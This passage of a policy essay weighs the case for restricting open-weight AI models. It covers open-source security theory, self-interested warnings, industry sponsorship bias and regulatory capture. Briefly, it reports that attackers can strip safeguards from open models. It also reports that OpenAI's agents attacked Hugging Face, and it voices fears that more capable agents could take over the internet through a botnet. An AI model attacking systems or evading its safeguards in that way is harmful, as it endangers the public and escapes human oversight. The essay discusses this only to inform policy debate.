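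Anderson cites an estimate that finding flaws in a mature system takes three to five times as long without the source code. If it takes five times as long, a closed program tested for 10,000 hours has the flaws that an open program would have after 2,000 hours, but an attacker also needs five times as long to find them. Employees may test a program with the source code before its release, but Anderson expects outside testers to matter more in the end because there are many more of them.

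The result holds only if a program has many flaws, they are independent of each other, people find them at random, and programmers fix them immediately. Anderson didn't think real software met these conditions. IBM, for example, used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software only when customers reported it for the eighth time. Customers also put off installing updates, sometimes sensibly, because an update can break an important system. At the time, most network attacks used flaws that already had a fix.

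Other departures from the theorem's ideal conditions can favour either open or closed software. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly check whether Linux is vulnerable by reading its code, but has to do much more work to attack Windows. On the other hand, programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their code. Anderson's theorem therefore shows which conditions matter, but it can't settle whether a particular open program is safer than its closed competitor.

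Guido Schryen, an information systems researcher, later compared published vulnerabilities and fixes in widely used open-source and closed-source programs. He found that how well flaws were fixed depended more on the maintainer's policy than on whether the code was public.

Several serious incidents confirm that dangerous flaws can remain in public code for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until 2014. It let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Log4Shell, found in 2021, had been in a popular Java program for about eight years. It let attackers take over a computer by getting the program to record a line of text. Like most users in MITRE's survey, thousands of companies used both programs without checking the code.

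In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, after spending more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking slightly too long, and found the backdoor before it reached most Linux users. Public code helped him trace the problem, but openness had also let a stranger become a trusted contributor.

### Microsoft changes sides

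Microsoft eventually embraced open source. Its cloud business rents out computers that run Linux, and in 2018 the company bought GitHub, where many open-source programmers keep their code. In 2020 its president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft had been on the wrong side of history. Sam Altman used the same phrase about OpenAI five years later.

Microsoft and GitHub signed the July 2026 letter on open weights. It begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet and the US military. The signatories don't mention that Microsoft had tried to persuade the Pentagon to use less open-source software.

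Microsoft's change of mind isn't strong evidence about security, because its commercial interests changed as well. Open source also had self-interested supporters in 1998. Valloppillil noted that the hardware company Cobalt was funding Linux developers to avoid paying for Microsoft's server system, which cost $800. Cobalt wanted to sell a whole server for about $1,000. Nvidia now has a similar reason to support free models.

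### What the precedent says about Anthropic and OpenAI

The Microsoft case shows that a leading company can use security arguments against a free competitor while privately worrying about its revenue. That is a good reason to check what Anthropic and OpenAI say about open models, but not enough to conclude that they are insincere. People remember Microsoft's campaign partly because its documents leaked and open source succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often companies give such warnings dishonestly.

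The evidence against Microsoft was also more specific. Its staff treated open source as a commercial threat, and its representatives objected to research that would have made open-source software safer. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 remark about OpenAI's competitive reasons for secrecy is less damning, because he made it openly. No comparable internal document from Anthropic has become public. Anthropic has also warned about its own models, while Microsoft mainly warned about other people's software.

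Anthropic and OpenAI also have more independent support than critics of open-source software had. MITRE found nothing to suggest that banning open source would improve the Pentagon's security. AISI's hacking tests show that the danger is more than a marketing claim, though they don't show that restricting open weights would help either.

### A patch works differently on a model

People who run web servers usually want to install security updates, because they could be attacked themselves. But if Moonshot published a safer version of Kimi K3, someone using the current version to break into hospitals would keep using it. The history of Linux is therefore weak evidence about misuse, which depends on what a model can do even when it has no flaws.

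Snort and the other security tools in MITRE's study are a closer comparison, because attackers and defenders could use many of the same programs. MITRE was right that a ban would have taken these tools from defenders while attackers kept their copies. That is also a strong argument against banning American companies from using K3, whose weights are already public. But it doesn't settle whether Moonshot should publish a much more capable model next month.

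Open weights are also harder to inspect than open code. A programmer can find a mistake in a password check by reading the code, but can't tell from reading billions of numbers that a model will help somebody make a weapon. Researchers can learn a lot by testing and retraining a model whose weights they have, which is an advantage of openness. But Microsoft and the other signatories go too far when they infer from open-source software that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety.

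Anderson's formula can even support a short delay. Suppose a new AI model makes flaws in ordinary software five times easier to find, and a particular program has already had 10,000 hours of testing without it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker starts finding flaws in that program five times as fast as before. Defenders can use the model too, but they need 8,000 hours of testing with it to bring the attacker back to the old rate:

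*5 × K / (10,000 + 5 × 8,000) = K / 10,000*

The new model gives neither attackers nor defenders an advantage in the long run, but attackers do better in the meantime unless defenders get the model first. Defenders can run many copies at once, so the 8,000 hours might take only a few days, but companies may then need months to install the repairs. The useful length of a delay therefore depends more on how quickly hospitals and water companies install repairs than on how fast the model works. The calculation covers only software flaws, not biological attacks.

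## Does a self-serving motive make the argument wrong?

Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to warn the Pentagon about open-source software, but that didn't make the warning false. MITRE still had to work out what a ban would do. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar interest in restricting open-weight models. That interest can't make an argument for delay wrong, but it is a reason to trust their claims less when nobody else has checked them.

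### Attacking the source of an argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whoever makes it. Suppose Dario Amodei argues that attackers can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that they can therefore remove them from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is open-weight. The conclusion would follow just as well if a Moonshot engineer made the same argument.

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* describes the closely related ad hominem fallacy as criticising a speaker's character or circumstances instead of trying to disprove the argument. If the criticism is that the speaker stands to gain, textbooks usually call it a circumstantial ad hominem.

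Some philosophers think people make this mistake less often than textbooks suggest. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, David Hitchcock argues that someone who points out a vested interest usually means only that listeners should be careful. He asked a climate scientist about a slide that attributed almost all criticism of climate predictions to people with much to lose. The scientist agreed that he wanted his audience to scrutinise the critics' arguments, but only after Hitchcock suggested this reading.

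Hitchcock's account is probably too generous to the dispute over AI. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", he implied that the company's fears were exaggerated as well as profitable, but we can't tell from Anthropic's profits whether they were exaggerated.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, take a middle position. In one of their examples, Wilma tells Bob that reports exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think this is a good point, especially if Wilma hadn't disclosed her board seat, and that she now has to give Bob a better reason to believe her. But Bob would commit a fallacy if he used her board seat to end the discussion, whatever she said in reply.

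Wilma would be open to criticism whichever side she took. If she said acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could ask why she helped run a coal company. Amodei is in much the same position. When he says AI is dangerous, critics ask why he builds it or accuse him of trying to shut out competitors. If he said it was safe, they could accuse him of protecting his sales.

Krabbe and Walton propose letting Wilma answer, for example by citing an independent agency's investigation. Amodei can cite AISI's hacking tests in the same way. If the tests support a claim he makes, his shares in Anthropic no longer matter to that claim.

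Douglas Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) lists questions for judging attacks on people who don't practise what they preach. Two of them also work well for accusations of bias: whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic is concluding that the speaker is less credible or that the claim is false. A child whose mother smokes can fairly doubt her sincerity when she lectures him about smoking, but she may still have good evidence that smoking causes lung disease.

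### When we have to take somebody's word

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests are often among the easiest of these to learn about. If the novice has no other reason to prefer either expert, they should trust an unbiased expert more than one with a clear bias.

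Goldman points out that a bias can make even a sincere expert less accurate, so we can discount Amodei's warnings without deciding whether he believes them. But Goldman's rule applies only when a novice has nothing better to go on, and a reader who can check a premise doesn't need to know who profits from it.

AI companies often ask for trust because outsiders can't do this checking:

- **Unpublished tests.** A company may report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not publish the questions or the model's answers. It may have a good safety reason for this, but readers can't tell whether the result was alarming or the company was just being cautious.
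- **Chosen thresholds.** OpenAI wrote the scale on which it rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", and also did the rating. A lower threshold would produce more warnings from the same test results.
- **Omitted evidence.** Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the company publishes only the alarming result, every word of its report can be true and still mislead people.

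### Which premises have outsiders checked?

The table sorts the factual claims behind the time-window argument by who has checked them. The last claim is usually left unstated, but the argument depends on it, because a delay is much less useful if attackers can get the same help from a closed model.

| Claim | Who outside the closed developers has checked it | What still depends on a company's word |
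|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models | AISI, for hacking | Much of the evidence about biological weapons |
| Open-weight models catch up after some months | AISI, for hacking, and Epoch AI, for general ability | How long a developer had a capability before releasing it |
| Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards | AISI and other researchers | Very little |
| Defenders use the extra time to prepare | Maintainers who fixed flaws found by Mythos, and researchers who counted firms' disclosures | Why Anthropic chose particular firms, and most of what they did with their access |
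| Closed developers keep attackers out in the meantime | Amazon's researchers and outside security experts, for Fable, who disagreed about how serious its weakness was | How many attackers a developer catches, and how many it misses |

Tests can't settle whether delay is worth its drawbacks, because that requires weighing safer hospitals against slower research, higher prices and more concentrated power. Anthropic's answer isn't wrong just because the company has a commercial interest in it, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority on this question.

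The discount therefore applies unevenly, and it matters most for the last two claims in the table.

### How much should we discount a warning?

A warning is evidence of danger if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says how much difference the warning should make:

*odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if safe)*

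Suppose we initially think a new model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability, which is odds of 1 to 1. A neutral tester warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A warning from this tester multiplies the odds by 9, so they become 9 to 1, or a 90% probability.

Now suppose a firm that profits when people are afraid warns about 95% of dangerous models, but also about 70% of safe ones. Its warning multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only about 1.36, which raises the probability from 50% to 58%.

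The firm misses fewer dangerous models than the neutral tester, but its warning is weak evidence because it would probably have given the same warning about a safe model. The result depends heavily on the rate of these false alarms, as the next table shows for a firm that flags 95% of dangerous models in every case.

| Share of safe models the firm warns about | Probability of danger after its warning |
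|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 50% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows Anthropic's real rate of false alarms. But the calculation shows that critics would need evidence that Anthropic warns even when there is no danger. Evidence that it warns often isn't enough, because its models might often be dangerous.

A company's self-interested warning about its model is no reason to think the model is safe, unless the company is more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones. That could happen if it exaggerated the power of a harmless model to impress investors but kept quiet about a dangerous one to avoid a government ban. That is a much more specific accusation than self-interest, and it would need its own evidence.

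The self-interested firm's silence is also informative. The firm stays silent about 5% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, so its silence lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to 14%. The neutral tester's silence is only slightly more informative, lowering the probability to 10%.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. If five firms with the same bias judged the model separately, their warnings would raise the probability to 82%. If one firm judged it and the other four repeated its warning, the probability would stay at 58%. Goldman makes this point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would be less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when the first is right.

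AISI's agreement with a company's claim about its own model is stronger evidence than repetition of that claim by safety groups, journalists and politicians, because AISI runs its own tests and would disagree if the model did poorly on them.

### Warnings that hurt the speaker

A developer that sells or promotes open-weight models has the opposite bias. Suppose it warns about only 30% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. It warns much less often than the closed developer, but when it does, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 50% to 86%.

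Z.ai's support for stricter limits on open models goes against its own interest, because those limits would apply to its own releases. The same is true of the admission in the July 2026 industry letter that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Both statements deserve more weight than they would if they came from Anthropic. But neither includes an estimate of how large the risk is, so they are better evidence that a problem exists than that it justifies delay.

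Closed developers also sometimes say things that go against their interests. For example, Amodei said that banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop attackers, even though such a ban would have sent customers to Anthropic.

It isn't always clear whether a statement helps or hurts the company that makes it. When Anthropic warns about its own models, it may impress investors, but it may also frighten customers or officials. Its warnings about Moonshot's and Z.ai's models are a clearer case, because Anthropic gains if customers avoid those models. Those warnings deserve more skepticism until someone else has checked them.

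### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine offers much better data on how money affects expert opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with only 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers compared more than 8,000 trials. The abstract of the Cochrane review reports that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked well. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found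 that a product worked well, we would expect about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones to do so.

Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched the studies' own results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Standard checks for bias in a study's methods couldn't explain the industry's more favourable findings. However, Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers couldn't combine 19 papers on the size of the drugs' effects. The review therefore shows that sponsored studies report favourable findings more often, but not how much they exaggerate the drugs' effects.

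Sponsors can influence a study without inventing data. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways, such as through the questions they ask, the design, the analysis, which results they publish, and the "spin" in the conclusions.

Studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, suggest that industry funding influences findings most where other researchers are divided. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compared 89 economic studies of whether the drugs were worth their price. For patients who already had cardiovascular disease, 14 of 16 studies without industry sponsors were favourable, as were all 30 industry-sponsored ones. For people who didn't yet have the disease, only 8 of 19 studies without industry sponsors were favourable, compared with all 24 industry-sponsored ones.

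The gap can be even wider in opinion pieces, which are closer to policy advocacy than trials are. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* looked at articles about a drug that helps people stop smoking. Among articles that a drug company had funded or whose authors had financial ties to one, 84% were positive about the drug's role, compared with 39% of the other articles.

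Industry-sponsored studies do not always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored animal studies of statins reported smaller benefits than those without industry sponsorship. Even so, 18 of 19 studies with industry money reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

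### What tobacco research adds

In June 1986, *The Times* of London reported that passive smoking posed "no significant danger", citing a study that it said involved over 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the result for lung cancer came from just 47 married patients who had never smoked. The range of uncertainty ran from half to 2.4 times the normal risk, so the result could neither establish a danger nor rule one out. Within days, the Tobacco Advisory Council, which the tobacco industry funded, was publicising the newspaper's account.

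The study's lead author, P. N. Lee, replied in *Passive smoking* (1986) that the 47 patients were only part of the evidence, and that he and his colleagues had based their conclusions on all the evidence available. Knowing who paid Lee wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the range of uncertainty would have been just as wide if a cancer charity had funded the study.

Knowing about Lee's interests became more useful to readers when he published a book on the subject. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that the book didn't disclose Lee's work as a consultant to the tobacco industry. Law also found that it left out respiratory disease in children, one of two areas where he said the evidence of harm was considered conclusive. Knowing about the consultancy would have given readers a good reason to look for missing evidence, but they would still have had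 to find it.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The ratio of 1.27 shouldn't be used to decide how much to discount Anthropic's warnings. Drug companies exaggerate the benefits of their products, and tobacco companies played down the dangers of theirs, but critics accuse closed AI developers of exaggerating danger, sometimes in the models they sell. A count of how often AI safety studies find danger, sorted by who paid for them, would be much more useful than a number from medicine.

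AI companies do have the same ways of influencing research. They choose their tests, decide which results to publish and write their own summaries. Readers should therefore pay more attention to a company's data than to its conclusions.

The statin results suggest that we should be most sceptical of self-interested claims where independent experts disagree. AISI's tests support the companies' claim that closed models are better at hacking, so distrusting the companies changes little on that point. Experts disagree much more about whether defenders use a delay well enough to justify it, so a company that profits from delay shouldn't be our main source on that question.

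Disclosure alone may not help much. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at prominent trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials whose full plans were available and 84% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. If AI companies published their test plans, outsiders could spot problems more easily, but they would still have to check the plans.

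### Sellers of chips, cloud services and open models

The same discount applies to companies that profit when people think open models are safe, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. Suppose such a company tells the public that a model is safe for 95% of safe models, but also for 70% of dangerous ones. Its reassurance lowers the probability of danger only slightly, from 50% to 42%. The same reassurance from the neutral tester would lower it to 10%.

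Companies that sell open models also have a self-serving motive. They want people to download their models, so they have little reason to advertise the dangers. Moonshot included almost nothing about risks in its technical blog when it announced Kimi K3, and buyers could infer very little from that omission about whether K3 was dangerous. AISI's joint test with its American counterpart was far more informative.

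Defenders of open models also rely on claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as Mozilla's estimate of how much of the world's AI work runs on open models. The estimate may well be accurate, but a reader who wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about misuse should want it for Mozilla's estimate too.

The companies' financial interests are no reason to give their arguments less weight. Nvidia's profits don't affect whether defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, just as Anthropic's profits don't affect whether anyone can recall published weights. When both sides have large interests at stake, knowing about those interests helps a novice less in choosing between them, so Goldman's other kinds of evidence matter more.

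### What if the interested parties know the most?

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, because they see the training data, the results of failed tests and the accounts of people they have banned. Someone who listens only to disinterested experts might therefore miss the first signs of a real danger.

This is a good reason to listen to Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to stop discounting their warnings. Suppose an honest outsider has so little access to a model that it warns about 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. Its warning raises the probability of danger from 50% to 60%, hardly better than the 58% from the biased but well-informed firm. If the outsider gets enough access to perform like the neutral tester in the first example, its warning raises the probability to 90%.

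Past predictions can help too. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can judge today may become easy to check later. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but can see whether it happens. OpenAI's tentative 2019 warning about GPT-2 counts slightly against the company, because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it published the full model.

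Anthropic's claims about software flaws are easier to check than a prediction that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Maintainers can examine their own code without trusting the company's motives, but nobody wants to wait and see whether the pandemic prediction comes true.

For claims like that, outsiders can at least examine the company's reasoning. METR, for example, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and pointed out how much the company relied on a survey of its own staff. Readers who knew only about Anthropic's commercial interest would have been right to be suspicious, but they wouldn't have known which part of the report was weak.

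## How could release rules resist capture by large developers?

Somebody has to decide what AI developers may release, even if the decision is to allow everything. Legislators can't remove developers' interest in that decision, but they can write rules that are harder for developers to turn to their advantage.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard, defines capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture is weak if the rule favours the industry but still leaves the public better off than having no rule, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule. Evidence that Anthropic shaped a rule is therefore a reason to repair it, and a reason to repeal it only if the capture is strong.

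Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation. Most of Meta's lobbying on state bills fits that description better. A design that only stops closed developers from winning restrictions could leave other companies free to block every rule.

### The same threshold for open and closed models

A rule can cover any model that reaches a given level of dangerous capability, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. A company that keeps its weights closed then can't ask for a restriction on open competitors without accepting it too, and its own models will usually reach the threshold first. Existing rules and proposals differ in which models they cover.

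| Rule or advice | What it covers | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same duties as closed models |
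| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Small open developers fall below the line |
| US Commerce Department advice, 2024 | No threshold yet | Monitor the risks, don't restrict |
| Federal pre-release review, 2026 | "Covered frontier models", if the developer agrees | Reportedly no open models so far |

The EU's exemption spares open developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and business customers. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models above the systemic-risk limit. Open developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as closed developers must.

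A limit based on computing power is easy to check and hard to manipulate. Its safety flaw is that it misses a capable model that needed little computing, perhaps because its developer distilled it from a better one. A limit based on tested capability would catch that model, but somebody has to choose the tests. *Beyond the Binary* also warns of the opposite unfairness, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little.

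Applying the same threshold to every model also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A rule that every dangerous model must have a withdrawal procedure would stop only open releases, because published weights can't be recalled. The rule should instead be based on how much harm an attacker could do with the product as sold or published. Examiners would have to try retraining open models, so those models would fail more often, which would weaken competition. If examiners skipped the retraining to look even-handed, they would pass models that attackers could easily make dangerous.

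The choice of which risks to test for also affects which developers a rule burdens most. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei asked for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The last two mostly concern the leading developers, since few others could automate their own research. Testing only for the first two would fall more heavily on open models.

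### Sparing small developers the bill

If a law required an audit that cost every developer $2 million, that would be 20% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million a year, and 0.4% for a firm at the $500 million Illinois threshold. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn, it would be about 0.003%.

Exempting firms with less than $500 million in revenue therefore spares those the audit would burden most. It also avoids penalizing growth, because a firm that crosses the threshold spends only 0.4% of its revenue on the audit. If the threshold were $10 million, a growing firm would suddenly have to spend a fifth of its revenue.

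Exempting developers with low revenue makes the rules less safe, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A startup with sales of $10 million could adapt a powerful model and publish the result, and nobody could recall it. A better exemption would still require audits of small developers' models but not make the developers pay for them. If 20 small developers a year had models above the capability threshold, their audits would cost $40 million, or about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue. The government could pay for the audits itself or charge the largest developers. Small developers would still lose some weeks waiting for the results, and large developers, if charged, might demand a say in how the government spent their money.

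Developers can also easily hide revenue in a subsidiary. SB 53 deals with this by counting affiliates' revenue, so Google couldn't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its open Gemma models into a small subsidiary.

### Evidence before restrictions

Rules could also require officials to publish their evidence before they restrict a model, including an estimate of how much risk the model would add beyond what people can already do. The Commerce Department's 2024 advice to monitor open models before restricting them took roughly this approach.

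The federal pre-release review is a poor model for openness. President Trump created the voluntary review by executive order on 2 June, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). In late July the three companies read a draft of the detailed framework and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. The White House said it was consulting "many more" companies. When it announced in early August that it had finished the framework, it didn't disclose its contents.

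The edits may have been sensible technical corrections, but outsiders couldn't tell. If an agency published every draft with each company's changes, outsiders could easily test such suspicions.

According to Gioino, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standard makes a model a national security risk, what law allows the government to restrict it, which agencies decide, and what a company can do about a wrong decision. The answers would cover much of what a captured agency would want to hide, and officials could give them without revealing anything useful to a terrorist.

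Publishing the tests is harder because a detailed account of how a model helped to make a virus would be dangerous. An independent panel would have to read that part in private. But secrecy also makes it harder to compare models' risks. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as potentially high-risk for weapons of mass destruction, with an open DeepSeek model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Because Anthropic hadn't disclosed its specific tests and thresholds, the comparison can't show whether the DeepSeek model was as dangerous.

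Requiring proof before restricting a release reduces safety, because a developer can publish its weights while officials are still collecting evidence. An emergency hold of, say, 30 days would help, after which the government must publish its reasons or allow the release. Closed developers would have reason to try to influence how this power is used, since a 30-day hold on a competitor could benefit them even if the government found nothing. The hold should therefore apply to closed models on the same terms.

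Officials should compare each new model with both the latest open release and a fixed starting point, or a series of small increases could go unnoticed.

### Expiry dates tied to the lag

A restriction meant to give defenders time should end when it no longer does so. Legislators could set each restriction to expire after the time open-weight models currently take to catch up with closed ones, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for hacking, unless officials publish new evidence for renewing it. The restriction would end sooner if any developer beyond the government's reach published an equally capable model, because attackers could download that one.

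If this rule were written carelessly, restrictions would delay open models and increase the measured lag, which would then justify longer restrictions. To avoid this, legislators would have to use the lag measured before the restrictions began.

Developers would also have a financial stake in the measurement. The difference between AISI's figures of 4 and 7 months is worth about $1.7 billion to Anthropic, if it would otherwise lose a tenth of its revenue. A company with that much at stake would try to influence the choice of tests, so a public body such as AISI should do the measuring.

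Expiry dates on release restrictions would reduce safety if defenders weren't ready in time, since a statutory deadline doesn't make a hospital install repairs faster. They would still harm competition, because closed developers would get several months of exclusivity with each new dangerous capability. SB 53 has a milder safeguard, an annual review in which California's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions. Lawfare points out that definitions in current AI bills may not fit future models, which is a reason to require at least such a review.

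### Public money for safer open models

Governments could also make open releases less dangerous, so that fewer need restricting. *Beyond the Binary* suggests funding research on three kinds of protection: extra layers that make a model's safeguards harder to remove, encryption that lets only authorised users modify the weights, and "unlearning", which erases dangerous knowledge from a trained model. All three are at an early stage, and nobody knows whether they would withstand a determined attacker.

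For the most capable models, the paper proposes letting only verified researchers download the weights, as the medical database UK Biobank does with its data. Others could experiment with a model in a closed environment. This keeps some of the research benefits of openness but loses most of the competition, because a startup can't build a cheaper product on a model it may only study. The paper also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly in any form.

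The think tank behind the paper, the Centre for Future Generations, has since proposed using government purchases as well. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends directing some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in yearly public procurement to European open-weight developers, except where closed models are much better.

Open developers could capture this money just as closed developers could capture a licensing system. A company might relabel ordinary product work as safety research, or sell governments a second-rate model by stressing that it is open and European. The centre itself estimates that Mistral, the leading European developer, has models 6 to 12 months behind the best. Officials might also mistake a funded safeguard for a proven one and allow a release they should have stopped. Paying outside testers to try to break each safeguard before anyone relies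 on it would reduce both problems.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the argument about capture moved from open models to the speed of the whole industry. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly, because AI had started to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

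He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
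3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support. Trump refused to slow down. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

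### Who chooses the evaluators?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic chose its first evaluator, METR. An evaluator that a company can replace has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay it.

The company also controls what evaluators see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI haven't provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

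The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Anthropic both chose and pays this evaluator. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so the firm wouldn't depend on the contract, but the managers responsible for a $200-million-a-year account would still want to keep it.

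The obvious fix is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the evaluators. Good evidence for this comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. Under the experiment's rules, a central pool paid the auditors, officials assigned them at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less, though the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

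AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had auditors. Random assignment could reduce safety by sending a weak team to the most dangerous model. Evaluators who move between companies could also leak trade secrets. Even without leaks, the largest developers could absorb the fees and disruption most easily.

### Would an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman the next day with "go ahead". In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow frontier development by themselves. He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also thought they had ordinary business reasons for caution, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to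 huge claims.

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree not to compete, usually on price or output. If two companies agree to release better models less often, each can keep charging for its old model without worrying that the other will overtake it. Such agreements are suspect under US antitrust law whatever their purpose. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei as asking for an antitrust waiver to let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

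Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" but also propose a way to structure safety talks. The law is uncertain. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and still hadn't replaced them. It also cites an argument in ProMarket that Project Glasswing might break antitrust law because its members got exclusive access to Mythos.

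Sacks is right that either company can slow down alone. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. But a company that slowed down alone for a year would probably lose many of its customers to the other, which is why Amodei wants coordination. Sacks also undermines his own point about antitrust law when he writes that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two companies "to agree not to build it", because the law might forbid such an agreement between competitors.

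Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more persuasive because he accepts that slowing down may be necessary. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's essay partly supports this objection, since he promises extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If a slowdown did Anthropic no harm, we could not use it to judge the company's sincerity.

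Antitrust relief could be narrow. Developers could meet to share information about incidents, test methods and failed safeguards, but they couldn't discuss prices, customers or release dates. A government lawyer would attend, and the minutes would be published. The permission would expire after a year or two, and developers of open models would be included in the meetings. These limits would make the relief less useful for safety, because companies are less frank when others are watching and because the agreement Amodei wants is largely about timing. The meetings would still reduce competition somewhat, since companies that meet every month learn a lot about each other's plans.

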